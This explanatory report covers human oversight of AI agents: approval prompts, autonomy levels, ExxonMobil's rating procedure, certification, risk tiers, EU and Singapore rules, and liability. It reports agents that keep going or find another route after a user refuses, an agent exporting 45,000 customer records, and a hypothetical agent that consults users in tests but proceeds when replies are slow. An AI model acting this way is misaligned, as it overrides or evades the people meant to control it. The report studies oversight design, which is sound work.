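An approver can judge only what the request shows. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later action. For example, "Pay the March invoices" may be a good plan, but the agent may still type an extra zero. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) experiment, users first edited an agent's plan for everyday tasks such as making travel plans or exchanging currency, then followed its actions one step at a time. The researchers scored the plan and the execution separately.

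Requiring a person to approve each action works as supervision only if the person understands the request. In products already on sale, most requests show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Products that show more, such as a preview of the exact changes, usually do so for file edits, not commands. Approving a short command that runs a setup script authorises everything in the script, even though the request doesn't show the script's contents.

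*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request lacked the information the user needed to judge it. Some reports fall into both groups. The findings show that users who face too many uninformative requests may stop reading them. They don't measure how often approval fails, because people rarely report accidents that the approval step prevented.

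Repeated approvals are poor evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, suggests that they may come from fatigue and pressure to deliver. Asking for approval less often would help, provided that the remaining requests cover the dangerous actions. Safin and Balta describe a document sorter that does this by referring only uncertain cases to an expert. They call this escalation, and contrast it with a checkpoint, which stops an agent at a fixed step regardless of its output. Large payments need a checkpoint, because an agent won't escalate a mistake it hasn't recognised.

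If an agent asks for approval after it has already done something irreversible, it is only notifying the user. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent at a financial firm that exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request worded as routine administration. There was no approval step to prevent the export, and the log recorded it only after the data had left.

Supervision also depends on whether a user's refusal stops the agent. In 42 of the 695 incidents that the same study classifies, someone recognised the problem but failed to regain control. In 25 of those 42, the agent was working at a lower autonomy level and carried on, or did something worse, after the user objected. These cases show that a user can be closely involved in a conversation and still have no effective control over what the agent does. They don't show that low-autonomy agents are harder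 to stop, since such agents may simply be more common among the incidents. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes a further difficulty, which is that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies permission. This is useful if the user objected to the method, but dangerous if she objected to the result.

### Automation and control as two dimensions

In work published in 2020, Shneiderman, whom Morris and colleagues cite, treated human control and computer automation as separate dimensions. He rejects the assumption behind many autonomy scales that people must lose whatever control a machine gains. A piano gives the player a great deal of control with little automation, while an airbag is highly automatic and gives the driver no control when it inflates. A digital camera can be high on both, because it sets the focus and exposure while the photographer frames the picture, checks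 the preview and takes another if she doesn't like the result. Shneiderman wants designers to aim for high levels of both, whereas on a single scale they would have to compromise between the two.

Experience in aviation supports him at least in part. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines had ranked automation levels from low to high and later dropped the ranking. Pilots can turn on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in different combinations that don't form a single order. Jamieson and Skraaning had a similar problem when they tried to rate the automation in six nuclear scenarios from technical records. They could justify almost any rating, depending on what they counted.

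However, many decisions have to go to either the person or the machine. A payment either waits for the clerk or goes through without waiting. When the shutter opens, the camera uses either its own focus or the photographer's. Some decisions also have to be made too quickly to share. Bainbridge wrote that if a failure develops within seconds, an automatic system has to respond, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

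Shneiderman can accept all of this, because the reply shows only that a scale from human to machine makes sense for a single decision, not that one number can describe a system that makes hundreds. For example, a company could let its agent match invoices, detect duplicates and schedule payments, but have its staff decide whether to add a new supplier, the step where fraud is most likely. The system would be highly automated, and staff would still have a lot of control over that step.

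The camera is a favourable example, though, because a photographer recognises a bad picture at once and can usually take another. A clerk may not recognise a forged invoice, and he can't easily get the money back. Extra controls let people keep a high degree of control over a highly automated system only if they can tell when to use them.

### Which steps down the scale add control

Moving an agent from Level 5 to Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale lets its user refuse some actions. The user has real control if the agent requests approval before acting, the request shows what the action will do, the user can judge it, and a refusal stops it. A user who has turned on automatic approval, or who sees only a command they can't interpret, is only nominally an approver.

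At Level 3, the agent also asks users for advice, which gives them more influence over its goals. Users usually know what those should be better than the agent does. They gain less protection against errors in execution, because giving good advice about priorities doesn't help them notice a wrong account number. Level 2 also lets users edit the work and take it over, which is much more useful to someone who still does the job regularly than to someone who only watches. At Level 1, users still choose the steps. If the 2014 meta-analysis is a fair guide, this should best preserve their ability to cope when the system fails, though they would lose some of the benefit of automation when it works normally.

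A higher autonomy level doesn't always make an agent harder for a person to stop. An observer at Level 5 with a working off-switch may be better able to stop a harmful action than an approver at Level 4 if the agent responds to a refusal by trying another way to do it.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends testing how well people detect problems, intervene and recover, and how much time and effort this takes, rather than just checking that an approval button exists. The company with the invoice agent could mix a few fake invoices in with real ones, make sure the fake ones can't be paid, and count how many the clerk refuses. It should do this sparingly, because Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate.

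## How an autonomy level is assigned, certified and regulated

A company that has tested its supervisors still has to decide how much independence to give each agent. *Separating Capability from Permission*, by Haining Zheng and five colleagues at ExxonMobil, describes one of the most detailed published procedures for doing so. They added the procedure to a review process for AI projects that the oil company had already run for two years, with risk questionnaires and trained risk advisers.

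### ExxonMobil's two ratings

Reviewers give each system two ratings. The Autonomous Capability Level, from C1 to C5, rates what the system can technically do. The Allowed Autonomy Level, from A1 to A5, rates how much autonomy the company permits, which should never be more than it is prepared to be accountable for. The allowed level cannot be higher than the capability level, so a C3 system can run at A3 or below.

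| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or does simple reasoning when called | "Hands on": people do the work and call the system for single tasks |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | "Instructions on": the system recommends, and people carry everything out |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a task that people define, like a junior operator | "Eyes on": the system acts under supervision, and its actions need approval, a way to undo them or some other protection |
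| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal, like a senior operator | "Mind on": people set the goal and the limits but don't approve each step, and some actions may be irreversible |
| 5 | Runs, monitors and adapts a whole operation, like a plant manager | "Mind off": people set policies, and the system makes the decisions within them |

The decision goes as follows:

1. Reviewers rate the capability of the whole system, not of each agent in it.
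2. They take the highest autonomy level that this rating permits, such as A4 for a C4 system.
3. They assess the risk of running the system at that level, using the company's existing questionnaire.
4. If the risk is unacceptable, they go down one level and assess it again.
5. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the company doesn't deploy the system, and the team has to redesign it.

Reviewers work down from the highest autonomy level, so the first one whose risk they can accept may not be the level that works best. A company might accept the risk of A4 but do better at A2, for example because its staff need to keep practising the work. Reviewers can choose a lower level, but the procedure doesn't prompt them to consider it after they find an acceptable one.

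The capability scale also leaves out reliability. It rates the kind of work a system can take on, so a C4 system that fails in one job out of three has the same rating as one that fails in one out of a hundred. Assessors have to account for this difference in the risk assessment, because no other part of the procedure does. The scale is partly a measure of feasible autonomy, since the definition of C5 includes the ability to operate independently for long periods. That helps explain why the capability and autonomy levels match so closely.

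The upper limits suit simple automation poorly. A spam filter that only recognises patterns would be a C1 system, limited to A1, where a person starts every task. But spam filters run without anyone starting them, and few people would want to approve each deletion. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, but their table does not include this exception.

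### Two systems that run below their capability

ExxonMobil has used the ratings on a system that repairs gaps in a large data platform, which includes live readings from drilling sensors. An employee can ask it to "find and fix data gaps". A supervising agent then calls one agent to find the gaps, another to work out the cause from the logs, and a third to start a repair job. Each of these agents alone is C3, but the reviewers rated the combined system C4 because it breaks a goal into tasks and coordinates them. It is not C5 because it doesn't continuously monitor itself and adapt.

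The company runs it at A3. An unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data that depends on the platform, introduce errors that go unnoticed, or waste computing power. A person therefore monitors the results, approves consequential actions, and can step in or reverse them. The system also has limits on how often it can repeat a step and keeps a log that nobody can alter.

The reviewers considered A2 workable too. At that level, the system would find the gaps and recommend repairs, and staff would carry them out. The company could start at A2 and move to A3 as its ways of undoing repairs improved, or return to A2 if conditions changed, without rating the system's capability again.

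The other system advises engineers on oil and gas wells. The engineers have about 20,000 unstructured field reports to review each year, and a wrong conclusion could endanger people and expensive equipment. The system can search databases and operating procedures, read engineering drawings, track sensor data and calculate what size of equipment a well needs. Reviewers rated it C3, with some signs of C4. It mostly sends each question to one specialist agent, whereas the data-repair system links several agents to reach a goal.

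The system runs at A2, so it recommends and the engineers decide. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record of correct answers, interpreting them often takes an engineer's judgement, and most physical actions are irreversible. For instance, if the system gets the size of a piece of equipment wrong, nobody can undo the mistake once the equipment is down the well. Fixed calculations and other automatic checks test the system's reasoning before an engineer sees the result.

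Both systems run one level below their maximum, although Zheng and colleagues say that a company may use the maximum if it understands and manages the risks well. The two cases show that a large company can apply the procedure to real systems, but they are much weaker evidence that the procedure makes those systems safer, because ExxonMobil's own staff rated the systems and the paper doesn't compare errors, costs or accidents at different autonomy levels. Zheng and colleagues also leave to future work the question of whether separate teams would give the same ratings. A useful trial would run the data-repair system at A2 and A3 on similar gaps and count the bad repairs at each level.

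### Reversibility and outputs that people can check

The data-repair system's actions are reversible and its outputs can be checked, and both counted in its favour. People are more likely to find a mistake if they can check the output, and the mistake does less harm once found if they can reverse the action. The system needs both, because an error in a reversible repair can still spread through the company's data long afterwards if nobody notices it.

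Lowering the autonomy level changes neither property. Safin and Balta point out that a person's approval doesn't make an action easier to undo. By running the oilfield adviser at A2, ExxonMobil gives the engineer a chance to notice a bad recommendation before it is carried out.

That chance is highest when the output is easy to check. If an agent wants to pay a large invoice, the payment would be hard to recover, but a clerk can compare the invoice with the purchase order, so requiring approval could prevent most of the damage. The oilfield adviser is a harder case because its answer is difficult to check and the action is irreversible. Zheng and colleagues argue that a reviewer can catch a flawed recommendation at A2, but they also justify A2 by saying that nobody can verify the outputs independently. An engineer's experience and the automatic calculations may well make up for this, but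 the company would have to test whether they do.

### Certificates from a third party

ExxonMobil rates systems that it builds and uses itself. A company that buys an agent has to rely on the seller's description, which is one reason for independent certificates. Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate", a digital document that sets the highest of their five levels at which an agent may operate. It would apply only to one combination of model, instructions, tools and working environment. Other developers and other agents could read it before deciding whether to work with the agent.

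To get a certificate, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case". The autonomy case is modelled on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use. It would set out what must be true for the agent to stay at or below a certain level, with arguments and evidence. The outside body would then run its own private tests. If the agent passed, the body would issue a certificate for that level. Otherwise, the developer would have to revise the agent or the case. Feng and colleagues suggest that the outside body could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company.

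The certificate could also guide safety testing. An agent certified for Level 4 or 5 might need closer testing of its long-term planning, while tests of a Level 2 or 3 agent could focus on how it decides when to ask for feedback. To help show that an agent is safe for high-stakes work, a developer could cite evidence that it consults its user before acting.

The developer would have to prove that the agent never exceeds its autonomy level, which is harder than showing that it usually consults its user. An agent might consult its user in every ordinary test but go ahead without an answer when the user takes an hour to reply. The tests would need to include slow replies, refusals and tasks that the agent could finish faster by ignoring its user.

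Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation is a poor test for certifying autonomy levels, because it can rate an agent Level 5 for being able to succeed alone, even if the agent always consults its user. An outside body that relied on that rating would refuse a Level 3 certificate to an agent that behaves as a Level 3 agent should.

A certificate would lapse when the agent's specifications or environment changed. For instance, an agent given a tool for editing a database might need approval in new situations. Moving it from a document editor to a shared whiteboard could change how it and its user divide the work. The developer would then repeat the certification process, perhaps more quickly for a small change. Developers replace models and edit instructions often, so how burdensome renewal is could decide whether anyone uses the certificates. Feng and colleagues have not tried the scheme in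 practice.

### Autonomy inside a risk tier

The TrustX ARC framework by Liu and colleagues makes autonomy one of several reasons for putting a system under stricter controls. Besides scoring the system from 1 to 3 on the twelve properties, an assessor picks one of Feng and colleagues' levels. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, Levels 3 and 4 as medium, and Level 5 as high. The results determine the tier:

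- Tier 1, low risk: every property scores 1. The controls include documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs.
- Tier 2, medium risk: at least one property scores 2 and none scores 3. The controls include an off-switch and closer monitoring.
- Tier 3, high risk: any property scores 3, or the system is at autonomy Level 5. The controls include validation by a third party and reports to regulators, and the board may have to approve the system.

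The rules also use the average score, with a threshold of 1.5 between low and medium risk, but the average never affects the result. If every property scores 1, the average is 1, and if any property scores higher, the system is already in a higher tier.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a typical decision-support system, such as one that helps doctors or financial staff. It is at autonomy Level 1 or 2 because a human makes the final decision. It scores 1 for autonomy and on seven other properties. Decision scope, the scale of potential harm and the risk from combining data each score 2, and data sensitivity scores 3 because the system may use regulated data. The total is 17, an average of 1.42 across the 12 properties, but the 3 for data sensitivity puts the system in Tier 3.

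Full autonomy can therefore raise a system's tier by itself, but low autonomy can't offset another danger. At ExxonMobil, reviewers respond to an unacceptable risk by lowering the autonomy level. Under ARC, lowering the decision-support system's autonomy wouldn't change its tier, because its highest score is for the data it can read. This rule is right, since supervising an agent more closely does little to protect patients' records if the agent can still leak them.

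However, the result is only as reliable as the scores. In another example, agents that carry out purchases and payments are placed in Tier 2 at autonomy Level 3. They score 1 for action authority, although the framework's rubric gives a 3 to agents that can carry out full transactions. Correcting that score would move them to Tier 3. Liu and colleagues call their scores illustrative and name subjective scoring as a main limitation. They recommend assessing each system separately rather than copying the result for its type.

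### What the EU's AI Act does with autonomy

These schemes are voluntary. Laws are binding, but a law can mention autonomy without attaching a duty to it. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which helps determine which software the Act covers. The definition sets no numbered levels and doesn't by itself impose extra duties on more autonomous systems.

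Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system's level of autonomy affects how it must be overseen. People must be able to oversee the system while it is in use, through measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official page with the amended text, says the purpose is to minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

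Under the EU AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its use, such as hiring or law enforcement, and usually not on its autonomy. A program that ranks job applicants for a recruiter can be high-risk even if she reads every application. If it rejects applicants without her, it needs stronger oversight, but its category doesn't change. An agent that pays a company's invoices unsupervised is probably not high-risk. Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, therefore applies to some systems that only give advice but not to some highly autonomous agents.

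The rules for general-purpose models also refer to autonomy. Under Annex XIII, the Commission considers evaluations of a model's capabilities, including its level of autonomy, when deciding whether the model poses a systemic risk. That status brings further duties. Here the law treats autonomy as part of capability rather than as a separate choice about how people use the model.

The oversight duty is not yet in force because a 2026 amending law, which *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Once the rules apply, regulators and courts will have to decide what counts as enough oversight for a given degree of autonomy, since the Act has no scale for this.

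### Singapore's guidance for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) specifically for agents, and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. In their research review, *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) described it as apparently the only formal framework that explicitly addresses agentic AI, with no equivalent from the EU or the United States.

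The framework separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow. This is close to what other authors call affordances. Confusingly, the framework also uses "capabilities" to mean action-space, so a better model with the same tools would have the same "capabilities".

In IMDA's framework, an agent's autonomy depends on both its instructions and human involvement. An agent that must follow a detailed procedure has less autonomy than one told to use its own judgement. IMDA adapts Feng and colleagues' scale into four degrees of human involvement, from a human who approves every action to people who may only audit the agent's work afterwards.

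An agent's instructions can suggest a different autonomy level than the degree of human involvement does. For example, an agent might follow a fixed twenty-step procedure every night with nobody watching. It makes few decisions of its own, but no human can catch a mistake before morning. A company that gave it a single autonomy rating would have to decide which of these facts mattered more.

The guidance treats autonomy as one factor in risk, along with the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions. It says people can't continuously oversee large numbers of agents, and recommends requiring human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also says companies should audit whether their oversight still works. The May version suggests tracking how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, which could help identify, for example, a clerk who approves every payment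 within two seconds.

None of this creates a new legal duty. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The guidance could still affect negligence cases, where courts often consider official guidance and industry practice when deciding whether someone took reasonable care.

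### Who pays when an agent causes harm

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief by Lisa Soder and three co-authors, proposes using autonomy to decide who is liable. Its model is British law on self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the car is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself, and responsibility shifts to the companies behind the technology. An earlier law protects that person from civil claims by having insurers compensate victims quickly. The insurers can then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the accident.

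Autonomy changes legal duties for vehicles, and the law mainly uses one threshold, which is whether the vehicle is driving itself. Soder and her co-authors extend the idea to a five-level scale for AI agents. The levels depend on how broad the agent's work is, whether the user or the agent decides when and how it acts, and which outside systems it can reach. The scale therefore combines autonomy with generality and affordances.

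Users would bear most of the liability at low autonomy levels, and developers would bear more of it at the highest. The brief is inconsistent about Level 3. In its summary, responsibility starts to shift at Levels 3 and 4, but the main text groups Level 3 with the levels where the user is in charge. If a Level 3 agent ordered $50,000 of the wrong parts, the developer might owe part of the loss under the summary and none under the main text. A legislator who wanted to use the scale would first have to settle where responsibility starts to shift.

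Autonomy might also affect which kind of liability applies. In most cases, a victim must show that someone failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, which usually applies to abnormally dangerous activities, a careful person can still owe compensation. Interface suggests that Level 5 agents might be dangerous enough to qualify, as might Level 4 agents whose built-in checks are too weak, but that agents at lower levels probably would not be. Developers would then have a reason to sell agents with working controls instead of fully autonomous ones.

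In Britain, a self-driving vehicle needs official approval before it can use the roads, which gives passengers some assurance that it is safe. AI agents need no such approval, so their users lack that assurance. Soder and her co-authors argue that users should therefore remain responsible for choosing an agent carefully. Otherwise, people might deploy the most autonomous agents in the belief that they would not be liable for any damage.

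The proposal is not law, and there was little evidence to support it even for cars. Self-driving vehicles were not yet in use on British roads when the brief came out in April 2025, so nobody knew whether the new liability rules would work as intended.

### Who sets the level

Most of these schemes assume that someone knows an agent's autonomy level, but several parties can change it. For example, the invoice agent's buyer lets it pay bills under $500 without a signature, but a clerk could then turn on a setting that approves everything automatically. The agent would pay suppliers with nobody involved, even though the product's documents still describe an approver.

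The schemes assign responsibility to different parties. Feng and colleagues treat the level as the developer's design decision. At ExxonMobil, the organisation that runs the system decides, and it can enforce its decision because it also builds the system. ARC relies on whoever fills in the assessment. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system can build in oversight measures, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. IMDA recommends dividing responsibilities clearly between the companies involved, and telling end users what the agent can do and what they are responsible for.

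A certificate or an internal limit should therefore cover the highest autonomy level that anyone can reach without someone else's permission. If the clerk can turn off every approval, the invoice agent should be assessed as a system that runs without approval, even if its default settings are cautious. The developer could also remove the automatic setting or let only the clerk's manager use it. Feng and colleagues' scheme has a gap because it requires the developer to renew a certificate after changes, but a customer may connect a new tool without telling the developer.

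Limits are more reliable when they are enforced outside the agent than through its own settings. A bank that requires a second signature on large transfers will still require it after a clerk changes the agent's instructions. ExxonMobil's data-repair system passes the requesting employee's identity to the tools that carry out the request, which should allow those tools to refuse anything the employee couldn't do personally.

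Who changed the level also matters for liability. If less control always meant less liability, the clerk and the company would reduce their responsibility by turning off the approvals. It would be fairer to hold people responsible for control they chose to give up, and the developer responsible for controls that it never provided or that failed to work. A court could apply such a rule only if it knew who had changed which setting and when. Interface recommends recording agents' decisions and the points at which control passes between agent and user, and the same log could include changes to permissions and approval settings.
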